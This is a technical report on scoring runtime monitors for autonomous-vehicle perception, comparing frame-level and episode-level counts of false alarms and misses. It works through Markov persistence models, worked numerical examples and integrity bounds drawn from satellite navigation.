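# Frame-level and episode-level counting of perception monitor alarms and misses

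## Perception monitors, frames and episodes

Perception software turns camera images, laser scans and radar returns into a description of a vehicle's or robot's surroundings, such as where the pedestrians are, how fast the car ahead is travelling and where the lane ends. A perception monitor checks, while the vehicle or robot is operating, whether its perception can be trusted at that moment, or whether an assumption engineers have made about perception still holds. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm.

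The rest of the machine works from that description. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has a typical layout. Its perception module passes a list of objects to a prediction module, which estimates where each will go. A planning module then picks a trajectory, and a control module turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner computes a path as though the pedestrian were not there, and nothing in its data shows the error.

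Older safety monitors are of limited use against perception errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these monitors check the system's decisions and often assume that perception is reliable. A perception monitor examines the inputs, inner workings or outputs of perception itself. Its alarm triggers a fallback, a safe response prepared in advance, such as switching to a fail-safe mode or handing control to a human operator (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022, *Monitoring of Perception Systems*).

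### What counts as wrong

Judging a monitor requires knowing when perception was wrong. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four ways in which the output for a single image can be incorrect: an object goes undetected, a ghost object appears, an object gets the wrong class, or its size is wrong. On the road, there is no true list of objects to compare the output with, so monitors rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between two sensors, an object that vanishes from one image to the next, or unfamiliar activity inside the neural network. Evaluators compare the output with the truth later, using recordings that people have annotated or a simulator that records the position of every object.

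There is still a choice of what to score a monitor against. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by what they look for: conditions outside those the system was built for (such as night or fog), inputs unlike the training data, or actual errors of the model. Ferreira and colleagues argue for scoring monitors against actual errors, because a network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. An exception is a monitor that checks an assumption behind a mathematical proof. In one technique explained in the tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, engineers verify only the last layers of a network, assuming that certain neuron values stay within the ranges seen in the data. The monitor checks those values and should raise an alarm whenever one leaves its range, whether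 or not the output is correct.

A monitor's score also depends on what counts as a perception error. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitor a detector that finds objects in laser scans. They label a scan an error if at least one road user, in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car, has no matching detection within 3 metres. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the standard benchmark scores for lane perception describe whole datasets and don't classify single images, so it defines failure as an average geometric error above half a metre. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) separates misperceptions from hazardous misperceptions, which lead to a collision, and holds that a monitor should ideally intervene only for the hazardous ones.

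### Four outcomes in a frame

A frame is one sensor reading and the perception output and monitor verdict that the system computes from it. The verdict is either an alarm or silence, and an alarm is either due or not, so each frame has one of four outcomes.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception wrong, or assumption broken** | correct alarm | miss |
| **Nothing wrong** | false alarm | correct silence |

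Two rates summarise the table:

- miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + correct alarms)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

The miss rate is the fraction of frames requiring an alarm in which the monitor raises none, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of frames requiring no alarm in which it raises one. Instead of the miss rate, many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

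A miss in this sense is a failure of the monitor rather than the detector. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian and the monitor raises an alarm, there is a perception error but no miss. The literature uses "false negative" for both, so a reported figure may refer to either. Needless braking is also ambiguous. A false alarm can cause it, but *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a ghost object in the perception output can too.

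Denominators also vary. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three scores named Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost. In the simple version that Dario and colleagues use, these are the numbers of correct alarms, misses and false alarms, each divided by the total number of images. On 2,212 synthetic images of runways, about a fifth of which the detector got wrong, three monitors working together had a Residual Hazard of 0.105 and an Availability Cost of 0.311. Using the groups in the table above, which divide misses by the images the detector got wrong and false alarms by the images it got right, the miss rate is about 52% and the false-alarm rate about 39%.

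High false alarm rates are not unusual for research monitors on hard tasks. When Yatbaz and colleagues set their best monitor to catch 95% of the frames with errors, it also raised an alarm in 76% of the frames without errors. When they set it to catch only half of the frames with errors, it still raised an alarm in 24% of the frames without errors.

### The same two seconds counted twice

Perception errors tend to last for several consecutive frames. A detector that misses a cyclist behind a parked van will probably still miss the cyclist a tenth of a second later. Alarms and misses can therefore also be counted by episode. A violation episode is an unbroken run of frames in which perception is wrong or an assumption is broken. It is a missed episode if no alarm comes in time to be useful. A false-alarm episode is an unbroken run of alarm frames during which nothing was wrong.

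(Work on robots often uses "episode" for something else, the robot's whole attempt at a task. When *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) gives a false-alarm rate of 8 to 9% for most of its simulated tests, that is a share of successful attempts, not of frames.)

The timeline below shows twenty frames, or two seconds at ten frames per second. Two imaginary monitors watch the same perception output.

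```
frame       1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
perception  .  .  .  .  .  .  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  .  .  X  X  .  .
monitor 1   .  F  F  F  F  .  m  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  .  .  m  m  .  .
monitor 2   F  .  F  .  F  .  m  C  C  C  m  C  C  C  .  .  C  m  .  F

X = perception wrong   C = correct alarm   F = false alarm   m = miss
. = perception right (top row) or correct silence (monitor rows)
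```

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms (frames) | 7 | 7 |
| Misses (frames) | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms (frames) | 4 | 4 |
| Correct silences (frames) | 6 | 6 |
| Missed episodes | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| False-alarm episodes | 1 | 4 |

Monitors 1 and 2 have the same frame-level miss rate (30%) and false-alarm rate (40%). Counted by episode, monitor 1 misses the second violation entirely and raises one false alarm, while monitor 2 catches both violations but raises four false alarms. The drawing counts any alarm during a violation episode as in time and treats a single silent frame as the end of an alarm, but real scoring needs more careful rules.

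### Who needs which count

Passengers and operators experience false alarms as interruptions. If a car brakes unnecessarily, it matters little to the people inside whether the alarm lasted four frames or eight. *Safe Perception* (2022) warns that a high false-alarm rate leads to frequent unwanted braking, and aims for false positives below 2% and false negatives below 0.2%. Neither percentage determines how often the car would brake in an hour. The tolerable number of interruptions depends on the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts a system that automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground, whose needless interventions seriously disrupt the mission, with elevator doors, which may reopen unnecessarily as long as they do not close on anyone.

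A safety argument needs the number of missed episodes. Antonante and colleagues simulated a car approaching a deer that its radar detected but its camera did not, and this disagreement set off an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The alarm lapsed when the deer left the radar's field of view, because neither the camera nor the laser scanner detected it and the sensors no longer disagreed. It returned when the radar found the deer again. A frame-level count records the lapse as a series of misses, but an episode-level count records no miss, because the car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop after the first alarm. The episode-level count is valid only if the car acts on that alarm and does not resume driving when it lapses.

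Benchmarks for classifiers count frames, mostly for convenience, because every frame is a labelled example and the standard scores apply directly. Some evaluations count whole test drives instead. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) caught 29 of 31 silent perception failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. From this, the paper concludes with 95% confidence that the monitor raises false alarms in at most 3.6% of normal scenarios. Converting this to an hourly rate requires knowing how long the scenarios last.

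The two counts differ in real experiments much as they do in the drawing. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors meant to warn of a simulated car's collisions, traffic-light violations and similar failures two seconds ahead. These monitors watch the whole driving policy, not perception alone, but the counting problem is the same. Frame recall was the share of frames in the warning windows that had an alarm, and event recall was the share of failures with at least one alarm in the two seconds before. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in at most 5% of frames outside those windows, the new monitor reached a frame recall of 0.300 on one driving policy, and a rival that tracks how consistent the car's successive plans are reached 0.145. Their event recalls were 0.497 and 0.505. The new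 monitor raised alarms in about twice as many of the warning-window frames without catching more failures, although its warnings came slightly earlier on average.

False-alarm rates can also differ depending on whether frames or drives are counted. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) ran Apollo through 75 simulated highway drives of about 22 seconds each, 25 of which ended in a collision. Its monitor flagged 48.9% of the frames in the last three seconds before a collision, but raised at least one alarm in all 25 collision drives. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5% of safe frames, but the per-drive precision of 37.3% implies alarms in 67 drives, including 42 of the 50 without a collision. Counting by drive can also overstate how well a monitor detects collisions. A rule-based safe-distance indicator was credited with three of the collisions, although all its alarms fell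 outside the three-second window.

### A running example

The calculations in later sections use one set of invented numbers. The set includes two persistence probabilities. A persistence probability is the chance that an alarm or a miss in one frame is still present in the next.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Frame rate | 10 frames per second (36,000 per hour) |
| False-alarm frames | 0.1% of frames |
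| Chance that a false alarm continues into the next frame | 0.9 |
| Length of a violation episode | 20 frames (2 seconds) |
| Frames of a violation episode that the monitor misses | 20% |
| Chance that a miss continues into the next frame | 0.95 |

A false-alarm rate of one frame in a thousand would be much better than the rates of the published monitors above, but it would still produce 36 false-alarm frames an hour. Those frames could be 36 separate interruptions or a single long one.

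The usual shortcut from frames to episodes is to assume independence, meaning that an error in one frame does not change the chance of an error in the next. Papers often make this assumption with little comment. Dario and colleagues state that they treat their images one by one. Antonante and colleagues derive a bound on the expected number of diagnostic mistakes that requires independent samples, and apply it to samples taken every 0.3 seconds in simulated drives. The rest of this report examines whether independence holds and how the counts change when it does not. It fails badly in the running example, where a false alarm continues into the next frame nine times in ten and a miss nineteen times in twenty. Under independence, a false alarm would continue about once in a thousand times and a miss one time in five.

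## Why errors and alarms persist from one frame to the next

Errors in consecutive frames are usually not independent, because their causes barely change between frames. At ten frames per second, a car driving at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres from one frame to the next, so a van parked 30 metres ahead looks almost the same in both images. A neural network usually gives nearly the same output for nearly the same input.

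Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, make this argument about vehicle detectors and give two examples from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. In one, a laser-based detector loses a car ahead for three frames in a row, probably because the car is distant and its black surface absorbs the laser light. In the other, the detector reports a nonexistent vehicle at the side of the road, apparently triggered by a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. The false detection lasts several frames and disappears once the moving sensor views the same objects from another angle.

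### Light, weather and occlusion

Some causes of error persist even when the viewing angle changes. Low sun can blind a camera for as long as the car keeps its heading, and a lorry can hide a motorcyclist for as long as the two travel side by side. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo's perception software on recordings from *nuScenes* (2019), a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. Detection rates were generally higher for less occluded objects. Occlusion changes gradually as vehicles move, so the chance of a missed detection also changes gradually.

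A shared cause can make a harmful sequence of errors far more likely than would be expected from the rate of single errors. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for building safety arguments about perception, describes a car waiting to turn left. If perception puts an oncoming vehicle in the wrong place for several frames in a row, it may also get the vehicle's speed wrong, and the car may turn into the vehicle's path. Precipitation can affect all of those frames. The method therefore lets the formula that links single-frame errors to harmful sequences vary with the conditions.

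A monitor's misses persist across frames for similar reasons. A monitor that compares sensors, like the one in the deer simulation by Antonante and colleagues, may raise no alarm for as long as all the sensors fail to detect the same obstacle.

### Trackers

Most driving systems pass detections to a tracker, which links them over time into one trajectory per object. When a detection is missing, the tracker can predict where the object has moved and keep reporting it for a while. This hides short errors from the planner, but not long ones.

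The safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows how abruptly the effect of consecutive misses can change. A car approaches another that has stopped in its lane. The tracker keeps the stopped car available to the planner through eight consecutive missed detections, then drops it after the ninth. Five more misses, fourteen in total, lead to a crash.

Many trackers lose a pedestrian within a second after the detector does. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven pedestrian trackers on identical detections, recorded by a mobile robot among people. In gaps where the detector lost a pedestrian for at least a second, the best tracker kept the right person in the right place for that whole second 45.4% of the time, and the next best 37.0%. The other five did so in fewer than 1% of the gaps.

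Trackers can also prolong false detections. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a nuScenes scene in which a tracker reported a nonexistent object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Avoiding the object would have required at most moderate braking in any one frame, between 0.2 and 1.6 metres per second squared. Kaul and colleagues calculate that, over the whole 19 seconds, this braking would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h.

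### Monitors that look at several frames

Some monitors would produce runs of alarms even if perception errors were isolated, because each decision to raise an alarm depends on several frames. Antonante and colleagues include checks across frames in a temporal diagnostic graph. A diagnostic graph records which tests are relevant to which possible faults. The temporal version connects the graphs from successive moments and adds tests that span them, such as checking that an obstacle does not vanish while it is still in view.

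One of their examples is a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. If the system classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it must still classify that object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. Suppose the probability is 0.9 throughout, except for a drop to 0.4 in frame 7:

```
frame                     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
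cyclist probability      .9 .9 .9 .9 .9 .9 .4 .9 .9 .9 .9 .9
rule broken, counting     .  X  X  X  X  X  .  .  .  .  .  .
  from this frame
alarm, if the monitor     .  .  .  .  .  .  A  A  A  A  A  .
  waits five frames
```

The drop breaks the rule for every starting frame from 2 to 6. A monitor that waits for all five later frames before checking a starting frame raises alarms in frames 7 to 11. One bad frame therefore produces five alarms, and frame-level scoring counts four of them as false. A monitor that reports a violation as soon as it detects one would raise a single alarm in frame 7. A rule in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) requires every object to reappear in the next two frames. By the same reasoning, one missing frame would break that rule for two starting frames.

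A temporal rule can also produce alarms much shorter than the error. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such rules while the system runs. One rule requires that any object detected with a probability above 0.8, well away from the edges of the image, was also detected in the previous frame with a probability above 0.7. If a detector loses a pedestrian for fifteen frames, the rule can't check that pedestrian during the gap because the detector doesn't report one. The rule fails only in the frame when the pedestrian returns. Frame-level scoring would record fifteen misses and then a false alarm.

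Learned monitors may use overlapping windows too. Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that reads up to eight successive laser scans, so two consecutive outputs can share seven of their eight inputs. They note that earlier monitors for laser-based detectors checked each scan separately. The outputs of those monitors are still correlated, because successive scans are so alike.

### The two-state Markov model

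The simplest model of persistent errors has two states, correct and wrong. The chance of each state in the next frame depends only on the state in the present one, which makes it a Markov chain. It has two parameters:

- *a*, the chance that an error begins in the frame after a correct one
- *b*, the persistence probability, the chance that an error continues into the next frame

In the long run, errors must begin as often as they end. If *s* is the share of frames with errors, then (1 − *s*) × *a* = *s* × (1 − *b*), which gives the long-run share. The mean times in each state follow from the chance of leaving it:

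- long-run error share: *s* = *a* ÷ (*a* + 1 − *b*)
- mean length of an error run: 1 ÷ (1 − *b*) frames
- mean length of a correct stretch: 1 ÷ *a* frames
- chance that an error run lasts at least *k* frames: *b* to the power *k* − 1

Errors are independent from one frame to the next when *a* and *b* are equal. The same model describes alarms or misses if "alarm" or "miss" replaces "error". In the running example, a false alarm lasts 10 frames on average, and a miss would last 20 if the violation episode were long enough.

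Both sequences below have errors in 8 of 40 frames, or four seconds at ten frames per second.

```
A   ..X.....XX.....X.....X....XX......X.....
B   .................XXXXXXXX...............

X = error   . = correct
```

They are typical of these settings:

| | Sequence A | Sequence B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an error begins (*a*) | 0.2 | 0.031 |
| Persistence probability (*b*) | 0.2 | 0.875 |
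| Long-run error share | 20% | 20% |
| Mean length of an error run | 1.25 frames | 8 frames |
| Mean length of a correct stretch | 5 frames | 32 frames |
| Runs lasting 9 frames or more | 1 in 390,000 | 1 in 3 |

The last row uses nine misses because the tracker in the stopped-car example drops its object after that many. With the settings of sequence A, an error run would almost never last that long. With those of sequence B, about a third of error runs would, and about 18% would reach the fourteen misses that cause the crash.

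Wrongly modelling misses as independent can itself cause errors. Motro and Ghosh use the example of the black car that vanished for three frames. The tracker's initial probability that the car exists is 99.9%, and its model has independent misses in 5% of frames. Under this model, the chance of missing an existing car three times in a row is one in 8,000, so the probability of existence falls to only 0.11. Motro and Ghosh then add a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which follows a two-state Markov chain. With the same 5% share of misses, but with misses that tend to persist, the probability of existence after three misses is 0.875.

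### Where the model fails

In the chain, an error's chance of ending in the next frame doesn't depend on how long it has lasted, so very long runs are extremely rare. With a persistence probability of 0.9 at ten frames per second, about one run in 20 million would last 16 seconds. Yet Kaul and colleagues show a detector missing a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, in a recording from Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such runs are, but it suggests that a persistence probability estimated from brief flickers would be a poor guide to the worst errors.

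A mix of causes can give run lengths a longer tail. Suppose 90% of error runs come from flickering detections and average 5 frames, while the other 10% come from occlusion and average 55 frames. The overall mean is 10 frames, the same as for a single chain with a persistence probability of 0.9, but 4% of the mixed runs last longer than five seconds, compared with 0.5% for the single chain.

The parameters also change with the scene. A distant car fills few pixels, so the detector may miss it often until it comes closer. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore fit a separate chain for each combination of position and visibility. They divide the surroundings into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep, with four levels of visibility, and use information from neighbouring zones where data are sparse. An object moves from one chain to another as it approaches or emerges from behind something.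 This accounts for causes that the dataset records, but a wet lens or a low sun would still shift the rates in many zones at once.

### Error share and duration in driving simulations

The model lets error share and run length vary separately, so simulations can test which of them affects a vehicle's behaviour. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) did this with Apollo in a driving simulator. They bypassed Apollo's perception software and gave its planner the true list of objects, with errors inserted.

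In the main scenario, the car approached another vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red traffic light. The vehicle ahead drove at 7, 10 or 15 metres per second, and a two-state Markov chain determined when that vehicle vanished from the list. Piazzoni and colleagues varied the long-run share of time in each state from 0 to 1 and the mean time spent in a state up to 10 seconds, and ran each combination at least 30 times.

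More runs ended without a collision as the car detected the vehicle in a larger share of frames, but only up to about 75% of frames. The longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect. Even when the car detected the vehicle in few frames, it could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

The experiment does not perfectly separate the error share from the mean duration. Piazzoni and colleagues plotted collisions against the longest gap in each run, which depends on both, because more time in error gives more opportunities for a long gap. Still, the result is what one would expect when a car follows another vehicle. The vehicle ahead stays in the car's path, so detecting it every few tenths of a second is enough to keep braking.

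The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. The simulated perception detected the pedestrian in every frame, but with some probability it lost the link to the previous frame and treated the detection as a new object. Safety fell as this probability rose. When it approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path, and did not brake. Frequent brief errors caused the problem here, so counting only long episodes would have missed it.

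The 2023 experiments replaced the hand-made error models with ones fitted to nuScenes and ran each combination of sensors and scenario 500 times. With errors typical of a camera alone, the car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With the errors of a laser scanner, alone or combined with camera and radar, it never came that close. Detection rates were similar, but the camera model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner did not predict the collision. Measuring the share of missed detections or their duration would not have revealed this problem.

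In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) looked at much shorter gaps. They simulated a car with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and inserted errors like those an attacker can cause by placing objects in front of a laser scanner. On a highway, the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at ten frames per second).

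| Highway following | Normal perception | Vehicle ahead disappears for over 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 27.3% |
| Average delay in braking | – | 0.6 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.9 s | 0.7 s |

Time to collision is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speeds. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its danger assessment, so the error kept affecting the car after perception had recovered.

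Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in 72.6% of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections alternated from frame to frame, the car alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Ganiuly and colleagues set emergency braking to begin when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. They report emergency braking in 6.1% of the runs with normal perception, although the time to collision in those runs never fell below 1.6 seconds. Both can be true only if the perceived time to collision differed from the real one. The study also did not hold the share of erroneous frames constant while varying the length of the gap, so it shows that a short unbroken gap can be dangerous but does not show that scattered misses would have been safer.

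### Run lengths in real data

Tracking research comes closest to routinely measuring run length. The nuScenes benchmark includes two time-based scores. Track initialization duration is the time from the start of an object's track until the system first detects it, and longest gap duration is the longest time for which the system loses the object. If the system never tracks an object, both scores equal the full length of the object's track. *nuScenes* justifies the second score by noting that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds, which applies equally to monitors. Some tracking papers, including *PolarMOT* (2022), report the average longest gap duration alongside the number of interruptions.

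However, an average of longest gaps doesn't show how run lengths are distributed, because it includes only the longest gap in each track and mixes objects lost for a moment with objects never found. The scenes last only 20 seconds, so no recorded run can be longer than that. The 19-second phantom that Kaul and colleagues describe nearly filled its scene and might have lasted longer in a longer recording.

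Yatbaz and colleagues provide indirect evidence that errors persist. They trained versions of their monitor to predict whether the detector would miss a road user some time later. They scored each version by the chance that it rates a random frame with an error as more suspicious than a random frame without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.692 for errors in the current frame and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the second score would be close to 0.5. Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible contributor to this result. The scores do not show whether the same error lasted the whole 1.5 seconds or a difficult scene produced several.

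Very little has been published on how long monitor alarms and misses last. Yatbaz and colleagues give false-alarm rates per frame, and the PerceMon experiments measured how quickly the tool evaluates its rules. How long perception errors last is a poor substitute for this data, because an alarm can be several times longer or shorter than the error that triggers it, as the cyclist rule and the PerceMon rule show.

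Persistence is easy to measure if the monitor's verdicts are kept in their original order. Piazzoni and colleagues estimated their chains by counting transitions, and the same method works for alarms. The persistence probability of a false alarm is the fraction of false-alarm frames whose next frame is also a false alarm. The frames must be spaced as closely as they are in operation. nuScenes has annotations only twice a second, and a false alarm that continues from one frame to the next with probability 0.9 at ten frames per second has about a 41% chance of ending before the next annotated frame.

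## Converting per-frame rates into episode rates

The number of separate alarms in an hour follows from the number of alarm frames and the mean length of a run:

- alarm episodes per hour = alarm frames per hour ÷ mean run length in frames

This identity holds because every alarm frame belongs to exactly one run, so the run lengths add up to the number of alarm frames. It doesn't depend on the two-state Markov model or any other assumption about how runs arise. The only inaccuracy comes from runs cut short by the start or end of a recording.

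The monitor in the running example produces 36 false-alarm frames an hour. If frames were independent, nearly every false alarm would last a single frame, and the monitor would produce about 36 false-alarm episodes an hour, or one every 100 seconds. With a persistence probability of 0.9, a false alarm lasts 10 frames on average, so the monitor produces 3.6 episodes an hour, or one every 17 minutes.

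The persistence probability gives the same answer. Each run has one last frame, so the number of episodes equals the number of alarm frames not immediately followed by another, which is 36 × (1 − 0.9) = 3.6 an hour. This holds for any recording if the persistence probability is measured over all alarm frames. The earlier mixture of brief flickers and long occlusions had a mean run length of 10 frames, so 36 alarm frames an hour would again give 3.6 episodes, although a few would be much longer.

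The mean run length must give each run equal weight. Picking alarm frames at random and measuring the runs around them oversamples long runs, because long runs contain more frames. In the two-state model with a mean run length of 10 frames, a randomly chosen alarm frame belongs to a run of 19 frames on average. In the mixture, the average is 64 frames. Dividing by 64 instead of 10 would give 0.6 false alarms an hour instead of 3.6.

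Changing the frame rate is a useful check on any conversion. If the same monitor ran at 20 frames per second and its alarms lasted just as long in seconds, it would produce 72 alarm frames an hour in runs of 20 frames, which is still 3.6 episodes. The independence calculation would give 72 episodes, wrongly implying that a faster camera doubles the number of interruptions.

### The chance of an alarm during a manoeuvre

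Satellite navigation uses a rearranged form of the same identity, with time in place of frames. An aircraft's receiver can check its own position using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which compares position estimates from different subsets of the satellites in view and raises an alert if they disagree too much. Advanced RAIM extends the method to several satellite constellations and two signal frequencies. In *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2022) calculate the probability that a satellite is faulty at a given moment by multiplying its fault rate by the mean duration of a fault.

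They also give a formula for the chance that a fault affects any part of an interval:

- chance of a fault during the interval ≈ fault rate × (mean fault duration + length of the interval)

The first term in the brackets covers faults already present when the interval begins, and the second covers faults that start during it. Strictly, the product is the expected number of faults that overlap the interval, so the probability of at least one such fault can't be higher.

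The formula also applies to false alarms. They begin at a rate of 3.6 an hour, or 0.001 per second, and last one second on average. A car that takes 10 seconds to cross a junction therefore has a 0.001 × (1 + 10) = 1.1% chance of a false alarm during the crossing. If the 100 frames were independent, the chance would be 9.5%. For a one-second manoeuvre, the formula gives 0.2%, which is more than a tenth of the ten-second figure because an alarm already under way affects a short manoeuvre as much as a long one. Blanch and colleagues note this edge effect in navigation, where the risk over an interval is not proportional to its length even when probabilities are small.

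### The chance of missing a whole episode

Misses need a different calculation because an episode is certainly missed if a run of missed frames covers all of it, and the mean run length doesn't determine how often that happens.

A violation episode in the running example lasts 20 frames, and the monitor misses each frame with probability 0.2. If misses were independent across frames, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion. If misses persist, so that each missed frame is followed by another miss with probability 0.95, the chance is 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 1 in 13 (7.5%).

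Unlike the 3.6 false alarms an hour, the 7.5% depends on the Markov model. Other patterns of misses have the same miss rate and the same persistence probability but very different consequences:

| Pattern of misses (20% of frames, persistence 0.95) | Episodes missed completely |
|---|---|
| Every run of misses lasts exactly 20 frames | 1% |
| Two-state Markov model | 7.5% |
| The monitor is blind throughout some episodes and misses only isolated frames in the others | 19% |

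In the top row, a run covers the whole episode only if it starts in its first frame, and a run starts in any given frame with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. In the bottom row, isolated misses make up 1% of frames and blind episodes another 19%. If the two rates are the same throughout the episode, these patterns give the lowest and highest possible values, 1% and 19%.

The bottom row is plausible for a monitor that compares sensors, because its misses depend on the type of episode and hardly on frame-to-frame chance. Evaluators can't infer this from the persistence probability alone, so they should count missed episodes directly when they have enough episodes.

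### Limits that hold under any dependence

A per-frame miss rate still limits the number of missed episodes when nothing is known about dependence. Suppose that an episode has *n* frames and the monitor misses each with probability *q*. The chance of missing all of them lies between these limits:

- lower limit: 1 − *n*(1 − *q*), or zero if that is negative
- upper limit: *q*

The upper limit holds because a monitor that misses every frame must miss the first one. The lower limit holds because the monitor catches each frame with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance of catching at least one of *n* frames is at most *n*(1 − *q*).

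In the running example, the limits are 0 and 20%. A monitor that missed exactly every fifth frame would never miss a whole episode, while one that missed either all or none of the frames in each episode would miss 20% of episodes. The lower limit is useful only for very poor monitors. For instance, a monitor that misses 99% of frames must miss at least 80% of 20-frame episodes.

If the miss rate changes during an episode, the upper limit on the rate of completely missed episodes is the lowest miss rate of any frame. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of frames when a pedestrian is 40 metres away but 2% at 10 metres. It can miss at most 2% of approaches completely. However, an alarm at 10 metres may come too late, so a useful limit should include only the frames before the deadline.

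Let *p* be the probability of a false alarm in each frame. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* frames is at least *p* and at most *n* × *p*. Over the 100 frames of the junction crossing, this chance is between 0.1% and 10%. Over an hour, *n* × *p* is 36, which is too large to limit a probability but still limits the expected number of false-alarm episodes. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour, however the frames depend on one another, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 frame in 3.6 million.

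The running example shows how independence distorts both kinds of error:

| | Independent frames | With persistence | Limits under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm episodes per hour | 36 | 3.6 | at most 36 |
| Chance of an hour without a false alarm | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.7% | 0 to 99.9% |
| Violation episodes missed completely | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.5% | 0 to 20% |

Assuming independence between frames overestimates how often false-alarm episodes occur and greatly underestimates how often episodes are missed. The false-alarm estimate is at least cautious, because it is close to the upper limit, but the estimate for misses is at the optimistic end of its range.

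Seeing 36 apparent interruptions an hour and almost no apparent missed episodes can lead a developer to make the monitor less sensitive, and therefore worse. If this raised the miss rate to 50% of frames, assuming independence would still give an estimate of only about one missed episode in a million, whereas with a persistence probability of 0.95 the monitor would miss 19% of episodes.

These distortions arise when errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. If errors tended to alternate with correct frames, as in the monitor that misses every fifth frame, assuming independence would overstate the number of missed episodes instead.

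### Hourly requirements in satellite navigation

In aviation, the permitted risk covers a whole operation, but the receiver calculates a new protection level for each sample. The protection level is a distance that should bound the error in the aircraft's position. *Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Song, Milner and Macabiau, 2024) describes this mismatch. *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM* (Milner, Pervan and colleagues, 2020) connects samples to the whole operation through a "number of effective samples". It does this for integrity risk, which is the risk of dangerous undetected errors, and for false alerts, which threaten continuity by interrupting an operation.

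For undetected errors, a hazard is a position error that exceeds its limit, with no alert, for longer than a fixed time to alert. Blanch and colleagues place imaginary checkpoints across the operation, spaced one time to alert apart, so every hazard spans at least one checkpoint. The chance of a hazard during the operation is therefore at most the sum of the chances, at each checkpoint, that the error exceeds its limit without an alert.

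For a 150-second landing approach this gives 25 samples, and for an hour of flight it gives 360 to 450, depending on the time to alert. The sum is valid however the samples depend on one another, although engineers often describe them as effectively independent.

The same reasoning would work for a perception monitor. If a car's perception is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm in 2 out of 100,000 frames, adding up the probabilities for all 36,000 frames in an hour shows that the chance of at least one such frame is at most 72%. If only undetected errors lasting at least one second are dangerous, checking every tenth frame is enough, and the limit falls to 7.2%. However, someone must justify the one-second threshold.

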